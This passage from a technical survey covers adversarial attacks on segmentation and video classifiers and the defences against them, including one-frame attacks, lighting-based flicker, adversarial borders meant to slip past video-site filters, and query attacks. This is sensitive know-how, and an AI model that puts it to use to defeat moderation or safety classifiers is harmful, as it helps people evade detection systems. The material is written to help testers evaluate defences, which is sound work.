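Another detector uses less computation and needs no masks or inpainting. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) cut overlapping crops from an image, segment each crop separately and compare the labels where the crops overlap. The labels mostly match on an ordinary image but tend to conflict on an attacked one. This is because a perturbation computed for the whole image depends on each pixel's surroundings, which cropping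 changes.

An adaptive attacker would try to make the model predict the same wrong labels across all the crops. If the defender picks the crops at random, the attacker can sample many of them at each step and follow the average gradient, as attackers do to make a patch work from different camera angles. Xiao and colleagues tested adaptive attackers and found that attacked and ordinary images still differed. Many detectors of the time were tested less thoroughly, but this 2018 test predates the stronger segmentation attacks in use today. The idea remains plausible, and it should be tested against those attacks before anyone relies on it.

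Halmosi and colleagues are sceptical of detection in general. Other detectors compare the outputs of several models, or of one model on several tasks, but an attacker can craft an input that misleads them all at once. Halmosi and colleagues call such methods useful in practice but not hard defences. Filters that try to remove the perturbation from an image before it reaches the network also call for caution. Croce and colleagues note that the inventors of such filters for segmentation tested them only against attacks with limited budgets, and that similar filters for image classifiers failed under stronger tests.

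### Which defence for which attacker

PIR-AT is the natural starting point for defending against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly, for example by uploading a doctored satellite image. The owner should train on adversarial examples only, use at least five attack steps, and pick the most robust backbone available. This gives useful protection against perturbations up to about 8/255 on a task with few classes and large objects. On a task like ADE20K, even a 4/255 perturbation removes nearly half of the model's mIoU, which adversarial training has already lowered. If small objects matter, the owner should use the model's scores on them to decide whether it is good enough.

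Certified defences suit owners who need a proof and face very small changes to their images. Before choosing one, the owner should convert the attacker's budget into an ℓ2 norm for the actual image size, because the result will often be far larger than any radius these methods can certify. If the budget is within the certified radius, SegCertify is the better choice when results can take a minute, as with medical scans read later, and a Lipschitz network is better for live video. A crop-agreement check is a reasonable addition in either setting if a person can review the images it flags, but it should not be the only defence.

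The attacker with the poster is the hardest to stop. Adversarial training at 8/255 does not prepare a network for a patch of arbitrary colours, and the ℓ2 certificates do not apply. Detection by masking fits the threat model if the owner sets the patch size correctly. At 10 metres from the camera in that threat model, a poster of one square metre covers 2.3% of a 1024 by 512 image. It shrinks to 1% only at about 15 metres, so the published certificate for 1% patches would not apply at closer range. Yatsura and colleagues found that detection still worked well with patches of up to 5%, so a larger setting is feasible. Speed is a bigger obstacle than patch size, because their detection runs took about 3.6 seconds per image on five graphics processors, and a car at 50 km/h covers 50 metres in that time.

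## Testing a video classifier

A video classifier gives each clip a single label, so PGD on cross-entropy does not have the problems it has with segmenters. The harder part of a test is deciding which changes to allow. An attacker can alter every frame slightly, alter one frame more strongly, shift the overall colour, or change only the edge of the picture. A viewer may notice some of these changes much more easily than others.

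### What time gives the attacker

A clip contains many more values than a still image, but neighbouring frames are often almost identical. This redundancy lets an attacker alter only a few frames, and it also means that a classifier can rely on some frames far more than others. Live video can be harder to attack because the classifier cuts the stream into clips, and an attacker who doesn't know where each clip starts may apply a change to the wrong frame.

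Most tests use convolutional networks whose filters span several frames. C3D typically takes 16 frames as input. I3D is an image network with its filters extended through time, and SlowFast has two branches that process the video at different frame rates. The older CNN+LSTM design extracts features from each frame and passes them to an LSTM, a network that keeps a running memory. The usual datasets are UCF-101, the smaller HMDB-51 (6,849 clips in 51 classes) and Kinetics-400 (about 240,000 training clips).

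Papers usually report a fooling rate, the share of correctly classified clips whose label the attack changes. Robust accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by one minus this rate. If a model has 65% clean accuracy and an attack has a 90% fooling rate, the model's robust accuracy is 6.5%.

### Every frame, a few frames or one

The simplest dense attack applies the fast gradient sign method to every frame at once. Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018) used it in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* against a network that classifies optical flow, the apparent motion between consecutive frames. Because traditional flow algorithms give no usable gradient, the researchers replaced them with a neural network that estimates flow. Every frame except the first and last affects two flow fields, one with the previous frame and one with the next, so its gradient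 is the sum of the gradients through both.

They also built a sparse version. It ranks the frames by the average size of their gradients, alters the highest-ranked frame, checks the label, and moves to the next frame if the label hasn't changed. A slower variant recomputes the gradients after each failure.

Another way to get sparse changes is to build sparsity into the objective. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018) uses the ℓ2,1 norm, which takes the ℓ2 norm of the change to each frame and adds up the results. In simplified form, the attacker solves

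min over δ of λ Σₙ ‖δₙ‖₂ − L(θ, x + δ, y)

where λ sets the price of a larger change. Suppose an attacker changes four frames by an ℓ2 norm of 1 each. The ordinary ℓ2 norm of the whole change is 2, but the ℓ2,1 norm is 4. Changing one frame by 2 gives 2 under both norms, so the ℓ2,1 penalty favours concentrating the change in fewer frames.

This attack was designed for networks with a running memory, which can carry the effect of an altered frame forward. On newer convolutional networks, an attack on a single frame did better. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, ran an iterative attack on one frame of a 32-frame clip:

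max over δᵢ of L(θ, (x₁, …, xᵢ + δᵢ, …, x₃₂), y), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

With perturbations limited to 8/255, this attack fooled I3D on 99% of Kinetics-400 clips, SlowFast on 96% and ir-CSN, a deeper network, on 91%. At a limit of 2/255, the rates were 83%, 73% and 60%. The older sparse attack fooled the same models on 81%, 72% and 68% of clips, but Hwang and colleagues don't give its perturbation size, so the results are only roughly comparable.

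The choice of frame matters a great deal in I3D and SlowFast, where every fourth frame was much more vulnerable than the others. I3D's first layer combines five frames at a time, and about 59% of its average weight falls on the last of the five. That layer moves forward two frames at a time, and a pooling layer then keeps one of every two results, so one frame in four has the most influence. In SlowFast, the vulnerable frames are exactly the eight that both branches read. The first layers of ir-CSN skip no frames, and all its frames are about equally vulnerable.

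A tester can find the weak frames without gradients. Hwang and colleagues added random noise of up to 64 levels to one frame at a time, and 100 clips were enough to identify the weakest position. An attacker has to know which frames of the original video reach the classifier. If a platform picks 16 frames at random from a ten-second video of 300 frames, a single altered frame has about a 5% chance of being selected. A test that feeds the network a ready-made clip leaves out this obstacle.

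### Flicker, borders and added frames

A flicker attack adds the same colour shift to every pixel in a frame and varies the shift from frame to frame. Each frame has three free values, for red, green and blue, so a 16-frame clip has 48. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, find the shifts by solving

min over δ of λ(β₁D₁(δ) + β₂D₂(δ)) + (1/N) Σ ℓ(F(xⁿ + δ), yⁿ)

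Here F is the classifier and N is the number of training videos, which is one if the attacker targets a particular clip. The loss ℓ falls to zero once a wrong class scores higher than the right one by a chosen margin. D₁ penalises large shifts, and D₂ penalises differences between consecutive frames and sudden changes of trend, which viewers see as flicker. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the balance between these two penalties.

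Attacks computed for individual clips fooled I3D every time, with an average shift of 1% of the brightness range. A universal pattern fooled I3D on 93% of clips but needed an average shift of 15.5%, or about 40 of the 255 levels.

Strong flicker alone accounts for part of that 93%. Pony and colleagues also tried random patterns that switched between the extreme values of the optimised one, and these fooled I3D 48% of the time. On R3D, another convolutional network, the optimised pattern succeeded 90% of the time and the random patterns 55%. A flicker test should include random patterns as a control, because otherwise a reader cannot tell how much the optimisation added.

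Flicker is also easy to produce in a room. Pony and colleagues produced their flicker patterns with a colour-changing light bulb while a camera filmed, and in one recording I3D labelled a person ironing as "drawing". The attacker needs to control the lighting but doesn't need access to the video file.

An attacker who controls the file can leave the picture unchanged and add a border around it. *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018) uses a thin, precomputed border. One intended use is evading a video site's filters. The objective is the same as for an adversarial patch, but the mask runs along the edge. In tests on still images, *Sparse-RS* (2020) let the attacker change border pixels covering 3% to 5% of the picture. A border one pixel wide covers 3.5% of a video frame of 112 by 112 pixels.

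The attacker can also add frames to the end of a video. In an example from *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (2019), adding a black frame with the words "thanks for watching" to a bench-press video did not change its label, but adding the same frame with a computed perturbation changed the label to "Surfing". The plain frame is a good control because it shows that not every extra frame confuses the model. A budget that covers only changes to existing frames would not cover this attack.

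### Attacking a stream

An attacker who has tapped the connection between a camera and a classifier must compute the perturbation in advance and cannot choose where the clips begin. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) computed ordinary perturbations for the same frame at two positions, fifth in one clip and ninth in another. The correlation between the two perturbations was only 0.39, so a perturbation made for one position fits the other poorly.

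Their solution is a repeating pattern p of 16 perturbation frames that works from any starting point. Roll(p, o) moves the pattern along by o frames and puts those that fall off one end back at the other. The attacker also wants to hide one kind of action without disturbing the rest, because a sudden run of strange labels might alert an operator. With T as the clips to hide, S as all other clips and Q as the probability the model gives to a clip's true class, the attacker minimises, over all offsets o from 0 to 15,

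λ Σ over T of −log(1 − Q(x + Roll(p, o))) + Σ over S of −log Q(x + Roll(p, o))

The first sum is small when the model misses the target action, and the second is small when it labels all other clips correctly. Li and colleagues tested the method on C3D with Jester, a dataset of hand gestures, and allowed changes of up to ten levels. The pattern hid the gesture "sliding hand right" in 85% of clips, averaged over all offsets, compared with 52% for a pattern trained without rolling. The model labelled 81% of other clips correctly, compared with about 90% of all clips when there was no attack.

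Pony and colleagues used the same rolling step for flicker. Their universal pattern fooled I3D on 83% of clips from an unknown starting point, against 93% when they could align it. Hwang and colleagues instead used the four-frame rhythm of I3D and SlowFast. They put a precomputed perturbation on four frames in every 32, at positions that leave different remainders when divided by four, so that one always lands on a vulnerable frame. When computed from 1,000 videos, the perturbation fooled both networks more than 70% of the time. But these universal changes used budgets of 32 to 64 levels, several times what the one-frame attack needs when the change is tailored to a clip.

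### Attacking through queries

An attacker without access to gradients has to estimate them from the model's outputs. Changing each value slightly in turn and measuring how the confidence score moves would take more than 600,000 queries per step for a clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels. Query attacks therefore search a smaller space. The table gives the number of free values for a clip of this size.

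| Change | Free values |
|---|---|
| Dense, all frames | 602,112 |
| One frame, or one pattern repeated on every frame | 37,632 |
| Border one pixel wide, different in each frame | 21,312 |
| One weight for each patch in an 8 by 8 grid per frame | 1,024 |
| Product of four short lists (TenAd) | 243 |
| Flicker | 48 |

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, published an early attack of this kind, V-BAD. It takes a rough perturbation from image models, divides it into patches, and uses queries only to find how strongly, and with which sign, to apply each patch. If u is a random list of patch weights and R(u) is the resulting perturbation, the estimated gradient is

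ĝ = (1/nσ) Σₖ uₖ · L(x + R(σuₖ))

where σ is a small step and n the number of queries. Weights that raise the loss count in favour of their direction and weights that lower it count against. V-BAD tries each u together with its opposite, uses 48 queries per estimate, and then takes an ordinary PGD step.

Later attacks reduce the search in other ways. A 2021 attack derives its search directions from geometric transformations, such as shifts and rotations, which take only a few numbers to describe. A 2020 attack uses the motion in the video to guide its random trials.

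Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025), in *TenAd*, write the whole perturbation as a product of four lists, for rows, columns, colours and frames:

δ(i, j, k, t) = λ · a(i) · b(j) · c(k) · d(t)

The lists have 112, 112, 3 and 16 entries, for a total of 243 free values. For any choice of lists, g is the smallest strength λ that changes the label, and the attack adjusts the lists to make g as small as possible. The attack needs only the predicted label, not a confidence score.

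*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) trains two agents to choose where to attack. One picks frames, and the other picks a large region in each frame and then a small patch inside it. The attack adds blur, dead pixels or noise to that patch and repeats until the label changes. It then removes any unnecessary distortion.

The results below are for untargeted attacks. Each cell gives the average number of queries and the success rate.

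| Attack | Model | Tested by | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD | I3D | Jiang and colleagues | 3,642 / 100% | 1,152 / 100% |
| V-BAD | CNN+LSTM | Jiang and colleagues | 784 / 100% | 197 / 100% |
| V-BAD | C3D | Ramesh Babu and colleagues | 4,890 / 75% | 4,107 / 78% |
| V-BAD | C3D | Haghjooei and Rezghi | 71,481 / 87% | 68,584 / 95% |
| Geometric | C3D | Ramesh Babu and colleagues | 7,045 / 75% | 5,082 / 84% |
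| Motion | C3D | Ramesh Babu and colleagues | 8,132 / 62% | 6,491 / 68% |
| TenAd | C3D | Haghjooei and Rezghi | 22 / 98% | 22 / 99% |
| Agents, noise | C3D | Ramesh Babu and colleagues | 2,829 / 96% | 320 / 100% |
| Agents, dead pixels | SlowFast | Ramesh Babu and colleagues | 419 / 94% | 203 / 99% |

Across four models, both datasets and all three distortions, the agents needed between 203 and 8,710 queries and succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Forcing a particular wrong label takes many more queries. V-BAD needed between 34,000 and 84,000 to do this, with success rates of 93% or more.

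TenAd's 22 queries would be a large improvement, but there are reasons to doubt the figure. Each gradient estimate takes five evaluations of g, and each evaluation tries several strengths. At eight tries per evaluation, one step would use 40 queries, and Haghjooei and Rezghi do not explain how they count queries. They also report about 15 times as many queries for V-BAD as Ramesh Babu and colleagues do on the same model and dataset. Some of that gap is because Ramesh Babu and colleagues stopped at 10,000 queries.

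The size of TenAd's changes is also unclear. In one example, Haghjooei and Rezghi add a constant such as 256 to every value in a clip and report that the frames look almost the same. Ordinary video stores values from 0 to 255, so capping the results at 255 would turn every frame white. Their software probably rescaled or wrapped the values for display, and nobody could upload the clip with its values out of range. Anyone repeating the test should save each altered clip as an ordinary video before querying the model, and count every query.

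The agents learn from the target model's confidence scores, but the reported average query counts cover only the test videos. With 9,000 training videos and 100 queries each, training would take another 900,000 queries. A company testing its own model can run that many, but the uploader in the video moderation threat model gets only 500 accept-or-remove verdicts. That uploader also sees no confidence scores, which V-BAD and the agents both require.

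### Judging visibility during playback

Most measures of visibility compare each altered frame with its original and average the results, so they ignore the order of the frames. If an attacker brightens every frame by four levels, the average change is four levels and the video looks very slightly brighter throughout. If the attacker instead brightens and darkens alternate frames by four levels, the average change is the same, but the brightness jumps by eight levels from each frame to the next.

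Pony and colleagues measure how much a pattern changes the pixels on average, which they call "thickness", and how much the pattern itself changes on average from one frame to the next, which they call "roughness". In a juggling video, a pattern with a thickness of 3.0% and a roughness of 4.8% was easier to notice than one with a thickness of 7.5% and a roughness of 2.2%, although the second changed the pixels more than twice as much.

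Comparisons between attacks show the same problem. *FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) scored several attacks on C3D with UCF-101 clips. The Sparse-RS attack and an attack that pastes patches into the video had similar frame-by-frame similarity scores, 0.77 and 0.73, where 1 means identical, but their scores for inconsistency over time were 5.7 and 65.3. Reporting only the similarity scores would make the two attacks look about equally visible.

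Researchers disagree about how noticeable sparse changes are. Pony and colleagues avoided them because they expected an isolated altered frame to look unnatural, and Haghjooei and Rezghi also say that altered key frames stand out from their neighbours. Hwang and colleagues showed 15 people an original and an altered video, one after the other, and asked whether they noticed a difference. The participants often spotted the change in a still of the altered frame. In the video, where the frame lasted 33 or 40 milliseconds, they reported a difference less often than they did for two identical videos. They noticed the flicker attack easily.

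This is the best evidence of the three, though the test used only four original videos and changes of up to 16 levels. It does not show that the universal one-frame attacks, at 32 levels or more, would also go unnoticed. For a moderation system, a tester should show people the altered clip without the original for comparison, at normal speed and after the platform's compression. The tester should also mix in unaltered clips to measure false alarms, and run a separate test for people who can pause the video.

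### Older networks and easy datasets

All the success rates above come from convolutional networks or the older CNN+LSTM design, and none from video transformers, newer networks that use attention to relate patches across space and time. In 2025, Tang and colleagues still described C3D and I3D as the standard models for robustness tests. They also tested two models that combine a video encoder with a language model, but they used perturbations taken from another network, so that test measures how well attacks transfer between models rather than worst-case robustness.

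Some of the results may carry over to transformers, because dense PGD needs only a gradient and query attacks need only the model's outputs. The four-frame pattern is less likely to carry over, since it comes from the way particular networks skip frames. A transformer that groups frames before processing them could have a different pattern, and using the random-noise scan to look for one would take little compute.

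The datasets are also a limitation. Both 2025 query studies used only HMDB-51 (2011) and UCF-101 (2012). Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Video Action Recognition* that one frame from UCF-101 or Kinetics-400 is often enough to identify the class. For example, a model can recognise cricket bowling from the pitch without using any motion. Attacking such a model may differ little from attacking an image classifier.

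Li and colleagues found that on UCF-101, repeating one fixed pattern on every frame worked about as well as using a pattern that changed over time. On the Jester gesture "shaking hand", which no other class closely resembles, the fixed pattern succeeded 71% of the time and the changing pattern 79%. A model that has to tell picking something up from dropping it therefore needs a separate test on data such as Something-Something, where most classes depend on motion.

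## Defending a video classifier

Most defences for video classifiers come from work on images. The owner can train on attacked clips, try to remove the perturbation before classification, or raise an alarm when a clip looks tampered with. With video, the owner can also change the order of the frames. Some of these defences kept accuracy above 90% under attack in their inventors' tests, but accuracy with one of them fell below 10% when other researchers attacked it.

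### What compression removes

Armory uses ordinary video compression as the baseline defence in its UCF101 scenario. The system compresses and decompresses each clip, then passes it to MARS, a convolutional network. The table shows percentage accuracy on 100 clips. On unattacked clips, accuracy is 92% without compression and 92% or 93% with it.

| Attack | No defence | Compression |
|---|---|---|
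| Frame saliency, ε = 0.004 | 0 | 81 |
| Frame saliency, ε = 0.008 | 0 | 47 |
| Frame saliency, ε = 0.015 | 0 | 23 |
| Border covering 10% of the frame | 0 | 3 |
| Patch covering 10% of the frame | 2 | 1 |
| Flicker, low visibility | 51 | 44 |
| Flicker, medium visibility | 39 | 40 |
| Flicker, high visibility | 37 | 38 |

These differences make sense given how compression works. A format such as H.264 describes each small block of the picture by its spatial frequencies and rounds the numbers, so weak, fine detail disappears. An attacker might change all 64 pixels in an 8 by 8 block by three brightness levels. An irregular mix of increases and decreases spreads over 64 frequency values of about 3 each, while a change in the same direction everywhere goes into a single value of 24. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 20 would remove the irregular pattern from a smooth part of the picture but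 keep most of the uniform shift.

Compression removes most of the weakest saliency attack, which changes pixels by about one level. Much more survives at ε = 0.015, or almost four levels. A border can have any colours, so the codec preserves it like any other strong edge. Rounding has the least effect on uniform colour shifts like Flicker's.

Compression doesn't help against flicker, but the fall from 51% to 44% under mild flicker doesn't show that it makes matters worse. That fall is seven clips out of 100, about what chance alone could produce, and the other two flicker settings each show a gain of one clip.

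It is unclear whether the attacks took compression into account. Armory's developers state that they computed the attacks on the undefended model for a satellite-image scenario, but they don't say how they did so for UCF101. Some evidence suggests that they attacked the defended model here. In another scenario, they omit some defended results because Armory's JPEG compression is not fully differentiable, which would matter only if the attack needed gradients through the defence. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* documentation, which covers an H.264 defence, describes a default way around this problem. In this method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real defence but computes the gradient as if it had left the input unchanged.

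Even if the attacks used BPDA, 81% is probably not the worst case. The approximation ignores the rounding, so the attack keeps adding fine detail that the codec then deletes. An attacker can instead optimise for patterns that survive compression. For still images, *Keep It Real* (2025) used strong adaptive attacks to break compression models whose reconstructions looked unrealistic. Models with realistic, high-fidelity reconstructions were much harder to attack, and misleading gradients did not appear to be the reason.

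Video platforms usually compress uploads, so they already have whatever protection compression gives. That protection would do little against the eight-level changes and borders in the moderation threat model.

### Adversarial training

In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) adversarially trained a 3D ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, on UCF101. They first tuned PGD's step size and found that the most damaging step was about 0.2(ε + 1), where ε is the attack's budget in brightness levels. For a budget of eight levels, the step is 1.8 levels. The table shows accuracy in per cent under white-box PGD.

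| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| PGD, ε = 8, step 1.8 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| PGD, ε = 8, step 0.9 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 19.5 | 11.0 |
| PGD, ε = 8, step 8 | 64.1 | 39.9 | 23.3 | 13.6 |
| PGD, ε rising from 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 |

Apart from the undefended model, the one trained with the most damaging step did worst at ε = 4 and ε = 8. Kinfu and Vidal conclude that the strongest attack is not the best one to train on. That seems to conflict with the image results, where training on weak one-step examples left networks vulnerable to iterative attacks. But this model labels only 29% of clean clips correctly, so it has barely learned the task, and the strong attack may have come too early in training. The last row fits this explanation. Raising the budget gradually gave the best robust accuracy, while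 lowering it from 12 to 0 left only 11.5% at ε = 8.

Even the best model loses about a third of its clean accuracy and withstands an eight-level attack on fewer than three clips in ten. More data might help, since UCF101 has only 9,537 training clips and the gap between training and validation accuracy widened as the budget grew. The attack was plain PGD, so a stronger one could lower the scores further.

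Training on several kinds of attack works better against borders and patches. Kinfu and Vidal choose each attack with a probability proportional to the model's current loss on it:

P(i) = L(i) / Σⱼ L(j)

If the loss is 3 on borders and 1 on patches, for example, three quarters of the training attacks will be borders. The classifier was trained on borders, patches and two saliency attacks, then tested on 100 clips. Its accuracy rose from zero to 80.2% under border attacks and from 7.0% to 67.5% under patch attacks, while its accuracy on clean clips was almost unchanged at 92.6%. Accuracy under flicker, which was left out of training, rose only from 42.3% to 53.1%. The owner should therefore train on every kind of change in the threat model.

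The highest scores came from adding a generator, a network that tries to reconstruct the clean clip before classification. Trained together with the classifier, it raised accuracy at ε = 8 to 63.8%. Kinfu and Vidal note that they did not attack the generator, so this figure is weak evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who knows about the generator. In the test with several attack types, the combined system labelled 79.3% of clean clips correctly but 86.6% of clips with adversarial borders. An attacker can always leave a clip unchanged, so a strong enough attack would never leave accuracy above its clean level. The higher score with borders means that the attack was too weak, and harmful changes that it missed may still exist.

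*Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (2020) puts a similar repair step inside the network, using added blocks that restore damaged features, and adversarially trains the whole model. On UCF101, this improved robustness to PGD, adversarial borders, blocked-out rectangles and salt-and-pepper noise. An earlier image defence by Xie and colleagues was ineffective on video in the same tests.

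Most of the extra computation for adversarial training happens before deployment, and video needs more of it because a 32-frame clip contains 32 times as many numbers as a single frame. Once trained, the classifier runs at its normal speed unless it also has a generator or repair blocks.

In a mixture-of-experts video model, a small network called a router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A perturbation could cause an error by corrupting an expert's output or by making the router choose the wrong expert. The attacks used in training and testing should therefore target both, using gradients through the router as well as the experts. All the defence results in this section come from convolutional networks, so they are weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models.

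### Shuffling the frames

Perturbations that work in one position in a clip often fail in another. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this as a defence by replacing each short group of frames with a randomly chosen group from nearby. With groups of three frames and a range of four, frames 14 to 16 might replace frames 10 to 12. The system classifies ten shuffled versions of the clip and combines the results.

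Shuffling a video's frames works as a defence only if the classifier can do without the correct order. Hwang and colleagues tested this on 1,900 Kinetics-400 clips that four networks all classified correctly. When they repeated a single frame for the whole clip, which removed all motion, the networks still got 62% to 69% right. Shuffling the frames lowered clean accuracy only to between 88% and 98%.

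Shuffling raised accuracy under an iterative attack at 4/255 from 0.3% to 94.1% on I3D and from 2.3% to 89.1% on SlowFast. X3D, a smaller network, reached only 37.6%, because perturbations against it transfer more easily between nearby frames.

Hwang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many random shuffles. Accuracy on I3D was 97.6%, higher than under the attack that ignored the defence. They suggested there were too many possible orders for the attack to cover. More likely, their attack was weak, since it also did less damage than the ordinary one when there was no defence.

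Later tests support this. In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked shuffling on SlowFast with Kinetics-400 clips, averaging gradients over 20 random runs. Accuracy fell to 3%, compared with 94.8% in the original test on the same architecture and dataset. An attack called TT, which combines gradients from several rearrangements of a clip, reduced accuracy to 5% without taking the defence into account. Li and colleagues had used much the same idea when they trained a perturbation to work from any starting frame.

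Shuffling is also unsuitable when the class depends on motion. Hwang and colleagues made artificial videos in which only the direction of movement identified the class. After full shuffling, accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images or video by removing a little noise at a time. To purify a clip, the defender adds enough noise to drown the perturbation and then has the model remove it. If z₀ is the clip in the model's compressed representation and n is random noise, the noisy version after t steps is

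zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

where aₜ falls from near 1 towards 0 as t grows. Too few steps leave the perturbation in place, and too many destroy the action that the classifier has to recognise.

DiffPure, originally an image defence, does this with random noise. VideoPure changes the procedure in three ways:

- It replaces the random noise with noise that the diffusion model predicts from the first frame, copied to every frame. This preserves the clip's structure better while still losing fine detail.
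- After each denoising step, it pushes the estimated clip away from the original input, where the perturbation is, while keeping neighbouring frames consistent with the motion.
- It classifies seven estimates from different stages and takes a vote.

Jiang and colleagues tested the defences on one UCF-101 clip per class, using only clips that the undefended models classified correctly. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a non-local network, a convolutional design that also compares distant parts of a clip. The attack budget is 4/255. The "PGD" and "TT" attacks don't account for the defence, but the other three do. DiffAttack computes more accurate gradients through a diffusion model than BPDA does.

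| Defence | Clean | PGD | TT | PGD with BPDA | Averaged gradients with BPDA | PGD with DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 8.9 | 11.8 | – | – | – |
| JPEG on each frame | 99 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | – |
| Shuffling | 95 | 84.1 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 5.9 | – |
| DiffPure | 94 | 88.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 39.6 | 65.4 |
| VideoPure | 96 | 94.1 | 55.4 | 100 | 97.0 | 89.1 |

VideoPure's accuracy under adaptive attack was 100%, again higher than its clean accuracy. Increasing the attack budget to 16/255 left accuracy at 100%, but PGD that ignored the defence reduced it to 73.3%. An attacker who knows about VideoPure can also use this simpler attack, so the adaptive result can't be the worst case.

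Jiang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.9% for VideoPure over the six attacks. An attacker would choose the most effective attack, which reduces accuracy to 55.4%. VideoPure's lowest accuracy is still higher than DiffPure's on both datasets and both networks they tried, ranging from 55.4% to 66.0% compared with 39.6% to 54.0%. On 30 clips under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, accuracy was 73.3% with VideoPure, 26.7% with DiffPure and 3.3% with shuffling.

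The 55.4% will probably fall further, because Jiang and colleagues designed the voting and the repeated optimisation partly to confuse the attacker's gradients and trap the attack in a poor solution. Obfuscated gradients caused the false confidence in DDC-AT, the segmentation defence that later attacks reduced to zero. VideoPure's advantage can't be relied on until someone has tested it with an attack designed for its voting scheme, or with query attacks that need no gradients. In transfer attacks at 16/255, which don't use the target's gradients either, it raised accuracy from 32.3% to only 50.8%.

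*Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* describes SecVID, which purifies video without a diffusion model. It converts the video into a sparse representation, groups similar values to remove small differences, and reconstructs the clip. On C3D and I3D, with UCF-101 and HMDB-51 clips, it improved accuracy by 38.5% to 866.2% over existing defences. These percentages are relative, so the upper figure could describe a rise from 5% to about 48%. To judge the defence, a buyer would need the absolute accuracy and results against an attacker who knows the grouping step.

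### Detecting inconsistency

Neighbouring frames in an ordinary video look alike, so a model's outputs for them should be similar. A perturbation can push the outputs for two almost identical frames in different directions. Kinfu and Vidal describe an early detector that uses optical flow to compare consecutive frames, and they point out that it can flag a clip but cannot recover the right label. When only a few frames are suspicious, a system can go beyond detection and rebuild each of them from its clean neighbours.

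Such a detector has the most evidence when the attacker alters one frame, and less when the perturbation is the same in every frame, as with a constant border or a single repeated pattern. A repeated pattern works about as well on UCF-101 as a changing one, so an attacker may be able to avoid this check with little loss of effectiveness. Ordinary cuts between scenes can also cause false alarms.

A second kind of detector checks the classifier's label against a vision-language model, which scores how well a picture matches a written description. If the classifier labels a clip "drawing" but its frames match "ironing" much better, the system raises an alarm. An attack computed on the classifier alone may well not change the vision-language model's answer. An adaptive attacker would add the two models' losses together to search for a clip that misleads both, so a useful test has to include that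 attack. It should also report alarms on clean clips, because the two models can give different answers for an unaltered video, especially when the classes differ mainly in motion.

### How far certificates reach

Randomised smoothing works for any classifier, including one for video, but the size of a clip makes its guarantee very weak. A 32-frame colour clip of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 4.8 million values, and changing each by 4/255 is a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 34. With 100,000 noisy copies, the procedure of Cohen and colleagues can certify a radius of at most 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Covering this perturbation would therefore require σ to be about 9, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that much noise would hide the video completely. Even a change of 4/255 to a single frame would require σ = 1.6.

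Smoothing can still help as an uncertified defence. Hwang and colleagues tried it on their four networks without computing certified radii. Accuracy was 76% to 81% on clean clips and 44% to 63% under the iterative attack at 4/255, but the attack did not account for the smoothing.

Robustness to sparse attacks is easier to prove, using an argument similar to the one behind Demasked Smoothing for patches. The system classifies each frame separately and chooses the label with the most votes. An attacker who alters k frames controls at most k votes, and switching a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the winner's lead by two. The label therefore cannot change if the lead is greater than 2k. If 22 of 32 frames are classified as "juggling" and five as the runner-up, the lead is 17, so an attacker can alter any eight frames by any amount without changing the result.

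This guarantee gives no protection against flicker or border attacks, which alter every frame. It also assumes that the attacker cannot change which frames the classifier receives by inserting new ones. Voting on single frames discards all motion, so, like shuffling, it is a poor choice for tasks that depend on motion.

### What a live stream allows

A defence for live video has to keep up with the stream and return each label while it is still useful. The table shows the extra work per clip and the lowest accuracy on UCF-101 at 4/255 in the tests by Kinfu and Vidal and by Jiang and colleagues. The adversarial training figure may include clips that the undefended model got wrong even without an attack, while the other figures cover only clips that the undefended models got right. The figures for shuffling and DiffPure come from the 30-clip test.

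| Defence | Extra work per clip | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, rising budget | None | 42% |
| JPEG | Compress and decompress every frame | 6% |
| Shuffling | Nine more runs of the classifier | 3% |
| VideoPure | 8.5 seconds | 55% |
| DiffPure | 37.8 seconds | 27% |

Jiang and colleagues measured the times on one graphics processor, an NVIDIA GeForce 3090. At 30 frames a second, 32 consecutive frames last just over one second, so VideoPure would need about eight of these processors to keep up with one camera. Each label would still arrive more than eight seconds late. That may be acceptable for moderating a broadcast with a built-in delay, but not for a robot that has to react to a gesture.

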